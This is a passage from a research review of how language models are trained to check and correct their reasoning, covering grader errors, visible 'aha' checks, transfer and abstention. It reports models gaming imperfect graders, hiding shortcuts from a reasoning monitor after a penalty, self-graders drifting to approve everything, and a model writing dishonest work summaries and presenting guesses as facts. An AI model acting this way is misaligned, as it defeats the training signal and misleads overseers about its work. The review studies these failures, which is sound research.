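| Outcome | Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Random errors, 5% | Misreads whether each feature is cited | 0.821 |
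| Random errors, 15% | The same | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% | The same | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model | Judges which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |

The model learned to hack the sufficiency and recall graders by citing almost every feature, since neither grader penalises irrelevant ones. One late explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision. This guarantees full marks for sufficiency, but the true score is about 0.55 (the harmonic mean of 3/8 and 1). At the end of the first run, the sufficiency grader's score was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

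The outcome grader failed for a different reason. The model nearly always named the right decision, so its answers to a question all got the same score, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal. Without a signal, the explanations drifted. In one later rerun on different software, the explanations worsened as much as they had under the sufficiency grader.

Random errors did about as much damage once they were common. A grader with a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features makes at least one mistake on about 80% of explanations. But the scores it gave were even lower than the true ones, so nobody would have mistaken the run for a success. The sufficiency grader's errors were more dangerous because the reported score was nearly perfect.

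The last three graders in the table did little or no harm because they still ranked explanations almost correctly. Leaving out one rule changed 10% of all decisions, but the grader without it preferred the worse of two explanations only about 4% of the time. GRPO and similar methods compare answers to the same question, so training can still favor the better answers when a grader is equally too harsh or too generous with all of them.

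Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that one can predict most of the outcome before training by measuring how often the grader prefers the worse answer and whether it tends to overrate or underrate answers. In their main set of runs, graders that overrated answers did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that underrated them, at the same rate of ranking errors. Their explanation is that overrating rewards a particular bad habit that the model can learn, while underrating mostly withholds reward from good answers.

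Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found the same asymmetry in arithmetic. They varied the direction of the reward's errors while keeping the total amount of error constant, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up less accurate when the reward was too high for wrong answers than when it was too low for right ones. However, Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on GSM8K in which randomly rejecting right answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones.

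The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software and settings, partly on another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The true score was lower than with exact training every time, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. They tested several explanations for this difference, and none held up. All the models had about 4 billion parameters and learned one narrow task. Training on 14 real sets of rules was inconclusive because those sets were too easy to give much signal.

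One pair of runs suggests that greater competence may not protect a model from damage by the sufficiency grader. The damage was 0.017 when Phi started from a level of 0.672, and 0.087 when it started from 0.764.

### When a penalty hides the shortcut

Hacking can also become harder to see. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

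During training, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but its solutions showed typical signs of shortcuts 26% more often. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase and these shares refer to the same shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

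The penalty changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts but did not make it take fewer. Similarly, rewarding the appearance of self-criticism, such as the phrase "let me check that", would probably produce more such phrases, whether or not the model checked anything. This is an inference, because Google tested a penalty and not a reward, but the models in *Stop Summation* did something similar when they learned to write highly scored planning without ever solving the problem.

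It seems safer to reward the result of a check, such as a verdict that matches the known answer or a correct revision, as PAG and Critique-RL do. Grading the criticism itself, as DeepSeek does to discourage invented faults, adds another learned grader that the model can also learn to please.

### Safeguards and their costs

Outcome checks are the best-tested safeguard. PURE needed answers for only a tenth of its questions to stabilise training, while VeriGate needs an answer for every question. Neither method can work where no program can check the result, and a model can behave badly yet still reach the right answer. In one run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the model began at step 361 to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers. The program accepted them, and training collapsed within five steps. Giving such solutions no reward hardly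 helped, because the model produced other forms of repetition that the detector missed.

A held-out grader can expose hacking where answers are unavailable, as Math-Shepherd did for VeriGate. It must stay out of training, because a model trained on its scores can learn to exploit it too. It must also be good enough and have different weaknesses from the training grader's. At the 2026 mathematical olympiad, an outside jury of language models overrated the same two proofs as NVIDIA's own verifiers. Even an exact measure can mislead if it rewards the hack. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules, the model that had learned to cite nearly everything got the highest overall score, because most features in those cases happened to count as relevant.

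Pessimistic voting collects several judgements of an answer and rewards it only if all of them are favourable. This suits the finding that overrating is usually the worse error, but on hard problems it leaves few answers rewarded. Suppose NVIDIA's proof judges, with the error rates measured on 300 proofs from its search, rewarded a model that proves one problem in ten. With the ordinary judges, 79% of the rewarded proofs would be wrong. With the strictest pair, the share would fall to 35%, but fewer than 3% of all proofs would be rewarded. GRPO would then get no signal from about 63% of groups of 16, because they would contain no rewarded proof.

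Graders that share a model's misconceptions add little to a vote. Tan and colleagues show how badly voting can fail when a model rewards its own most common answer. If 10 of 16 answers make the same mistake and 4 are right, the vote rewards the 10 and not the 4, so 14 answers get the wrong reward. To reduce such errors, they train several models, average their votes and use disagreement to limit the influence of confident mistakes. This method beat the best one based on a single model's own judgement by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on known answers. It supports pessimistic voting only indirectly, because it averages the votes instead of requiring unanimity, and training several models multiplies the compute needed.

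Testing a grader before training takes less work. Researchers can show the grader pairs of answers whose relative quality is known and count how often it prefers the worse one. The language-model judge in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment did so 9% of the time and tended to underrate answers, and training with it did no measurable harm. But the test needs trustworthy examples, including the kinds of bad answer that the model will later learn to give during training, such as "Thank you" in place of a proof.

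A model in training eventually produces answers unlike any that a fixed grader has learned from, so researchers can also retrain the grader on the model's latest output. Cheng and colleagues consider this essential but leave it to future work. DeepSeek retrained its proof verifier this way but did not measure how much hacking this prevented. Each update takes more computing and new labels, which again must come from either experts, who are slow, or a verifier, which may pass on its blind spots.

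## Whether the visible checking of reasoning models changes their answers

Models trained by RL on final answers alone often write "wait" or "let me check" as they reason, although nobody taught them a format for correcting themselves. These phrases do not prove that a model is checking anything, because RL on final answers can reinforce a useless check along with the steps that led to the right answer.

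### The "aha moment" and its critics

The best-known example of visible checking is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained it by RL directly from a pretrained model, with rewards only for accuracy and format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had written. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) quotes the model as writing, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment". *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes such self-reflection as emerging spontaneously from RL.

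*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) challenged this view by testing DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. On 500 MATH questions, the base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any RL. R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 RL runs starting from pretrained models that hardly used the word, accuracy on MATH rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of those runs, "wait" still appeared less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, and no similar phrase took its place. In OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 during a training stage before RL whose data included written-out reasoning, and RL later raised it from about 5 to 12.7.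 The word therefore usually comes from the training data, though some RL recipes multiply its frequency. Large gains in accuracy don't require it.

### What changes after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured whether checks change answers, which counting words cannot show. They studied reflection, the reasoning that a model writes after it has reached a candidate answer. They collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks.

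A language model read each output line by line and extracted every candidate answer, including any that needed only a trivial last step, such as adding two stated numbers. A program checked whether the answers were right. People reviewed 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94%. Kang and colleagues then compared the answers before and after each stretch of reflection.

Over 90% of the reasoning models' reflections confirmed the earlier answer, right or wrong. In most cases, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per output on MATH but 3.7 on the harder 2025 AIME problems.

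To find out why training on reflective reasoning improves models when reflection changes so little, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions that contained the right answer more than six times. They cut these solutions off at the first through sixth candidate answers and had the original model write a final answer from each cutoff. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each, so the sets with longer solutions covered fewer problems.

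They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set. With solutions written by Qwen3-8B, the models trained on the longest version were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later reflection for only 0.3. Later reflection contributed more with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, adding 1.15 points, compared with 2.65 from better first answers.

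Training on examples of successful correction did not make models better at correcting themselves either. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the share of training solutions in which a wrong answer became right ranged from 0% to 100%. The chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend. RL had a similar effect to fine-tuning on reflective solutions. In two other models, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but raised the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

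Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective solutions help because they show a model several approaches to the same problem. The model may also have learned to check its steps better before it states an answer, and this method would count that improvement as a better first answer. However, the text before the first answer did not get longer.

### Why most checks should confirm the answer

Most first answers in these experiments were right, so even a perfect checker would usually have confirmed them. The number of wrong first answers that reflection corrected is more informative. The published accuracies show only the net gain, which is the minimum number of wrong answers corrected. The last column of this table for Qwen3-8B is calculated from those accuracies.

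| Benchmark | First answer | Final answer | Gain as a share of wrong first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Average | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |

On this measure, reflection looks much more useful, at least outside the hardest problems, but the MATH figure is probably too high. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the model can seem to have corrected a wrong first answer. About 6% of the extracted answers were faulty, and only 7.8% of the first answers on MATH were wrong, so extraction errors could explain much of the apparent correction.

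Kang and colleagues also tested reflection by removing it. They trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning there. This cut token use by 29.9% but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more errors.

A check that leaves an answer unchanged can also justify more confidence in it, provided that the check would have caught some errors. Suppose that 81% of first answers are right and that a check catches half of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones. An answer that passes is then right about 90% of the time. If the check never catches an error, the figure stays at 81%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the first answers were wrong, as well as how often checks confirm them.

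### Checks during the reasoning

*First Try Matters* starts counting at the first complete answer, so it misses any errors that a model catches earlier. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole reasoning of four models on mathematics problems, using GPT-5 to label each step. Often about a third of the steps were reflective in the broader sense that the model commented on or reconsidered its own reasoning. In Qwen3-8B's outputs, 40% to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the approach.

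About 85% to 95% of the rechecks found nothing wrong, but the rest can still matter in a long solution. For example, if a third of the steps are reflective, half of those are rechecks and a tenth of the rechecks find an error, a solution with 180 steps contains about three corrections. Long and colleagues also suppressed rechecks that resembled earlier ones that had found nothing. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with little effect on accuracy, so many of the checks were probably unnecessary. The labels may be unreliable, however, because Kou and colleagues found that a language-model judge could reverse the trends in human labels of revisions.

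Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *FoE*. They compared the first solution in a model's reasoning with the alternatives that followed. On AIME 2025, excluding cases where both were right, Qwen3-8B went from a right first solution to a wrong alternative in 15.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 5.4%. This seems to conflict with *First Try Matters*, where the same model's final answers on the same benchmark were 2.9 points better than its first ones. The two papers may have measured different things, since a model can try a wrong alternative and still return to its first answer.

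Models also tend to be wrong more often when they change their approach partway through an output. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined over a million outputs, mostly from small models at different points in RL training. The models changed their approach in only 6.3% of outputs, and did not do so more often as training went on. On MATH, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in 14.4% of outputs with such a change and 32.7% of those without one.

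This does not show that the changes did harm, because changing approach makes more sense when an attempt is already going badly. Comparing outputs for the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points, but some attempts at the same problem still go worse than others. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro instead asked the models to reconsider after a complete attempt, accuracy on MATH rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

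### First impressions

Sometimes a model keeps checking because its result conflicts with an initial guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured such guesses by making models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. Asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess two. When it reasoned, it counted three but then checked its count several times.

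Dang and colleagues tested three models on several tasks and split the questions into halves by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer. In the main results, outputs were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger differences. Harder questions probably do not explain the extra length, because in the cases they examined closely, the models took about equally long to reach their first answer whatever the size of the difference.

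Dang and colleagues ran two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the results suggest that the guess causes some of the extra checking. In one, they deleted the question as soon as the model reached its first answer, which shortened the rest of the output by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on statements that gave a wrong answer to the question. Its outputs were 28% longer than after training on unrelated wrong statements, and its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%.

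The false first impression therefore caused some errors, but the model usually still reached the right answer. Its effect on the amount of checking persisted. Four existing methods for shortening reasoning did not remove the difference in reasoning length between questions with good and bad guesses. Checking a surprising result is sensible, but these guesses were unreliable. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's immediate guesses were right on 3.3% of problems and its reasoned answers on 76.7%.

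### Telling checking from its imitation

If a check is real, its result should depend on whether there is an error, and the model should use that result. Testing this requires changing the reasoning or looking inside the model. For example, Kou and colleagues had models continue partial solutions with and without a planted error, to see whether "wait" appeared more often after the error. In OLMo-3, RL made the word a better signal of errors, but also made the model more likely to write it when nothing was wrong.

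In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use their own checks. They slightly altered the numbers in a reasoning step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered. When the earlier steps are altered, a correct check should lead the model back to the right answer. If the model still follows the altered numbers, it has not used the check.

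They call a step decorative if its average effect on the model's confidence is at most half a percentage point. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. The test makes the model answer at once, so it misses steps that matter by changing what the model writes next.

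Zhao and colleagues also studied cases where a model wrote a correct check but did not use it and gave a wrong answer. Shifting the model's activations towards the pattern typical of influential steps corrected up to about 51% of these answers.

Another approach is to test whether a model's final answer can be predicted from its activations before it can be predicted from its written reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations. On fairly easy questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning, while another language model reading the text could not do so until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two kinds of prediction improved at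 much closer to the same pace, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

Much of the reasoning on easy questions may therefore be for show. But backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in outputs where the probe's prediction changed substantially, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues could not consistently show that these words appeared at the same moment as the internal changes, which would have been better evidence that the visible check changed the model's answer.

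Superficial correction is easier to recognise when a model has been told about an error. In the *FoE* experiments, Jiang and colleagues inserted a message into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that pointed out an early error. The model actually corrected the error in 67.1% of cases during the first solution, but in only about 5% during later solutions. In 64.2% of the later cases, it changed the wording but continued to reason from the error, and in the rest it refused to correct the error or left it alone.

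The 2026 measurements cover recent open models but not the leading closed models of late 2026. Outsiders cannot run the probing and steering tests on those models without access to their activations.

### Reflection on open-ended tasks

Mathematics problems have one right answer, so errors are relatively easy to recognise. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, on a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules. The models had to supply four questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing item from the test. The models invented the questions in half of the 64 sessions and looked for suitable existing trick questions in the other half.

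Three language models judged the questions, and any one of them could reject a question. The answering model was then told which questions had failed, explained why, wrote advice for itself and tried again. This raised the average share of valid questions from 23% to 44%. But the models had outside feedback and replaced only the failed questions, so the score could not fall.

The models succeeded 23% of the time on the first try. On the second, they recovered 21 of the 77 percentage points that had failed, a success rate of about 27%, which was only slightly better. The rate fell from 17% to 13% for invented questions and rose from 29% to 44% for existing ones. Asking for replacements without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, and models trained to reason did no better than the others.

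When a second try failed, it had the same type of fault as the first in 85.4% of cases. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce 74.7%, because some faults were very common. In one session, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly said the riddle was not part of the test. On its second try, it submitted the same riddle with the same justification.

The language-model judges agreed only moderately with people (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact rates are uncertain. The models were also told to reflect, and the checking they do unprompted may differ. Still, the lily-pad case shows that a model can state a rule correctly, apply it wrongly and repeat the mistake even after learning that its answer had failed.

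## How far trained correction carries over to new tasks

Nearly all the training described so far uses mathematics or programming problems, because a program can check the answers. People use language models for many other tasks, so the value of trained correction depends partly on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks or in situations outside the training.

A model can score better on a new task even if its trained correction did not carry over. The comparison model may have had less training overall, or the first answers may have improved while correction stayed the same. The test prompt may also include an instruction to look for errors, which users seldom give.

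### New problems and other models' answers

The simplest kind of transfer is to new problems of the same kind. For example, SCoRe raised the gain from revision on HumanEval from 3 to 12 points. Xie and colleagues tested transfer more widely with CTRL's critic, which they trained on about 18,800 programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder writing and revising the programs. They tried the critic on two more programming tests, the recent contest problems of LiveCodeBench and the basic tasks of MBPP+. They also had GPT-4o write and revise the programs instead of Qwen. The table gives accuracy after one critique, averaged over five runs.

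| Answering model and test | No critique | Untrained critic | CTRL critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 30.5% | 32.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen, MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.6% | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.3% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

With Qwen, the trained critic beat the untrained one by about a point on each new test, compared with 3.4 points on CodeContests. On MBPP+ it led to fewer repairs, with a fix rate of 11% against 16%, but it still scored higher because the break rate fell from 4.5% to 1.8%. On these easier problems, training helped mainly by teaching the critic to leave correct programs alone.

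The results with GPT-4o are mixed. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o fixed 5.8% of its wrong programs with the untrained critic and 3.2% with the trained one. The untrained critic was still ahead after five rounds. However, the percentages are consistent with a test of about 112 problems, so the difference is only about two problems, and the trained critic's lead with Qwen on the same test is about one.

These results at least measure correction, because all the critics commented on first attempts by the same model. But the critic was always told to look for faults, so the results do not show that it would look for them unasked.

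When a model learns to judge its own solutions, that skill can also carry over to judging other models' answers, as it did for the three models that Chen and colleagues trained.

### Other subjects with checkable answers

Xie and colleagues also tested their critic on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The critic wrote several critiques of each answer, and its choice was the answer it called correct more often. It chose the better answer 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was roughly level with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the critic had trained only on code. Comparing it with other models cannot show how much of this skill came from the training. The test also doesn't measure whether the critiques help a model correct its answers.

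Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Critique-Coder*. They trained Qwen3 models on about 23,000 programming problems. For a fifth of these, the model saw the problem with a program written by another Qwen model and earned a reward of 1 for correctly judging the program right or wrong. For the rest, the model wrote a program itself and earned a reward equal to the share of tests the program passed. A comparison model trained on the same problems, also for one pass through the data, but wrote programs for all of them.

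The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The logic score averages four BBEH tasks, such as puzzles about who lives in which house.

| Further training | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 46.7 |
| Writing programs only | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| 20% judging | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| 50% judging | 46.2 | – |
| Judging only | 44.5 | – |

Spending a fifth of training on judging raised the logic score by 6.1 points over the original model and by 4.0 over the model that only wrote programs. The 4.0-point gain is the better measure of what judging added, because both trained models had the same amount of data. That gain was similar on all four tasks, between 3.5 and 4.5 points, but the result comes from one model size.

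A model trained only to judge solutions lost the whole advantage in programming and performed slightly worse than the original model. Ruan and colleagues suspect that it got used to assessing solutions instead of producing them. They report this loss only for programming, so it is unknown whether the gain in logic would also disappear. Chen and colleagues found no such loss when their models judged their own solutions to mathematics problems.

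The logic scores measure ordinary answers, with no second attempt. To test whether the model could judge its own finished work, Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, criticise each one 64 times and submit the one with the most favourable verdicts. This brought no improvement. They did find longer reasoning on LiveCodeBench, which fits their argument that the training helps the model reason more carefully before it answers. Practice at judging code therefore improved first answers in logic, but did not give the model a useful way to check its finished programs.

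Another trained habit, consulting a textbook, has transferred further. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do this while proving theorems. A correct proof earned a reward, with a bonus if the model had used the book. On probability and statistics, which the training did not cover, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 86.7%. A model trained for the same number of steps without a book rose from 60.8% to 74.1%.

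Tests without the book separated better reasoning from better use of the book. Across all the tests, access to the book lowered the original model's accuracy from 55.7% to 51.5% but raised the trained model's from 71.7% to 79.5%. Of the 28-point gain with the book, 16 points came from proving theorems better without help and 12 from using the book better. Few studies of self-correction separate these two gains so clearly.

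The experiment shows that RL can teach a way of working that carries over to a new subject, although the model learned to look things up rather than to correct errors. When the researchers rewarded only correct proofs, accuracy could rise while the model consulted the book less. Rewarding right answers could similarly weaken checking if a model can earn the reward without it.

### Open-ended tasks

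McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, which was trained to review code, on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reviewed answers that had been rated flawless without seeing a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

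The fourfold difference may have arisen because the critic picked out the worse answers, pointed to faults that people would have missed, or persuaded reviewers of faults that were not there. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and reviewers did not confirm the other 76% of its reports as serious. Most importantly, McAleese and colleagues did not repeat this test with an ordinary ChatGPT model as the critic. The result therefore shows that a critic trained on code can be useful on other tasks, but not that its training made it useful.

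*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of how training that rewards the answers themselves transfers to new tasks. Comparisons between mathematics training and chat training usually change both the questions and the kind of reward, but this study varied them separately. Every run started from the same pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used 5,000 prompts, the same RL algorithm and 60 rounds of training.

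The prompts were competition math problems, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from checking the response against a known answer or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was not given a reference answer. The last two columns of the table show win rates in open-ended conversation, as judged by another language model.

| Prompts and reward | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
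|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, known answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, known answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems. Training on prompts with known answers also improved conversation, but much less than chat training did, and more of it didn't seem to help. An earlier model trained on 46 times as many such prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. The pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter model, and rescoring three of the runs with a second judge didn't change their order.

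Most correction methods reward the model for matching known answers, the kind of training that carried over less well to conversation. In the same study, mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points with almost no programming prompts, and 1,000 chat prompts were enough for most of the gain on MATH. Such quick, general gains suggest that RL was mostly bringing out abilities the pretrained model already had. A paper that reports gains in another subject from self-correction training should therefore compare them with the gains from ordinary RL of the same length, as *Critique-Coder* does.

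Yin and colleagues measured single answers, without long reasoning or any request to revise, so they did not test correction. There is little direct evidence on open-ended correction, and it is discouraging. When Weatherhead and colleagues had models replace faulty test questions, the second attempts succeeded barely more often than the first.

If correction does not carry over to such tasks, it can instead be trained on them directly, with the model grading its own answers. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tried this on instructions that combine several requirements, such as a length limit and a forbidden word. A language model turned each prompt into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that a grader judged the answer to meet. Exact rules gave the true score, which was not used in training.

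The true score on IFEval, a test of such instructions, rose by up to 11.1 points when a separate model did the grading. When the model graded itself without safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. It had drifted towards approving everything, which raised its reward without improving its answers. Dash and colleagues reduced the problem by continuing to train the grading on labelled examples and by penalising a general rise in approvals. Self-grading therefore still needed some outside information about which answers were good, which is scarce for essays and advice.

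### Questions that should not get an answer

People rarely ask a model to check its reply to a factual question, but a model that habitually tested its own assertions should still notice when the question lacks a necessary fact or rests on a false one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, without stating the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight or explains that the dose depends on it. Researchers call this abstention, which includes any reply that withholds a definite answer or points out what makes the question unanswerable.

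The benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some contain a false premise, and others leave out essential details. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues took word problems from GSM8K and deleted everything before the final question. They also included answerable questions, to catch models that abstain too readily.

In one comparison, two reasoning models did better on answerable questions than the ordinary chat models they were trained from, but their rate of correct abstention was 24% lower on average. It was lower even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training emphasises. Letting the models reason for longer generally raised accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged which replies counted as abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time,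 so small differences on single datasets mean little.

Both reasoning models had learned by imitating written reasoning, so this comparison provides little evidence about RL. Tülu 3, an open series of models with a published version after each stage of training, provides better evidence. Abstention got worse after the last stage, RL with verifiable rewards. This links the decline to that stage, but not necessarily to the reward, because there was no version trained for equally long in another way. RL was also not the only cause, since abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during SFT.

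Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward favours confident answers, and arithmetic supports this. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model should always guess. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a direct remedy, in which abstaining earns a reward c between 0.2 and 0.8 and the prompt tells the model how much is at stake. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above c.

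Newer work has mostly confirmed the problem. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was much larger for the reasoning versions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was. The researchers attribute the larger gap to reasoning training, but released versions of a model can differ in other ways, so the causal evidence is weaker than with Tülu.

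The models often notice that a question is missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that at most about a quarter of the reasoning was needed to identify what was missing, and the rest was largely redundant. Kirichenko and colleagues saw models express doubts in their reasoning and then give a definite answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), two models could recognise that a question was incomplete and still answer it, even after training with ordinary GRPO. For these questions, at least, models often fail to act on a check they have already made.

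Training can improve abstention when the reward targets it. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded correct outcomes and penalised reasoning that continued after the model had settled whether it had enough information. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, with little loss on answerable questions. But the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so this shows transfer only to very similar questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model specifically to abstain and explain what was missing, reaches a similar conclusion. Neither larger models nor stronger reasoners were consistently better at abstaining, so reliable abstention seems to need specific training.

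### What leading models report about their own work

The studies of abstention mostly use open models that are much weaker than the best current ones. The main evidence on the best models comes from their developers' own tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites one such test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models. It found that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of code work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

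Behaviour in daily use was less reassuring. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the same system card describes recurring failures in 886 real sessions inside Anthropic. Mythos 5 skipped verification steps that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a model can evidently write few dishonest summaries and still check its work poorly. Anthropic rated the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, as low and similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

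Progress looks slower on factual questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The test measures whether a model detects an error in the user's question, which may be easier than detecting one in its own answer.

None of these figures can be credited to self-correction training, because successive models differ in their data, size and many stages of training, and the comparisons don't isolate the effect of any of these. The comparisons also don't measure what share of its own factual errors a model notices and reports without being asked, which would matter most here.

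The table sets out the evidence from the nearest tasks to the most distant.

| Distance from training | Evidence | Told to check? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | CTRL's critic on two more programming tests | Yes | Moderate. Correction improved, but by about a point more than with an untrained critic |
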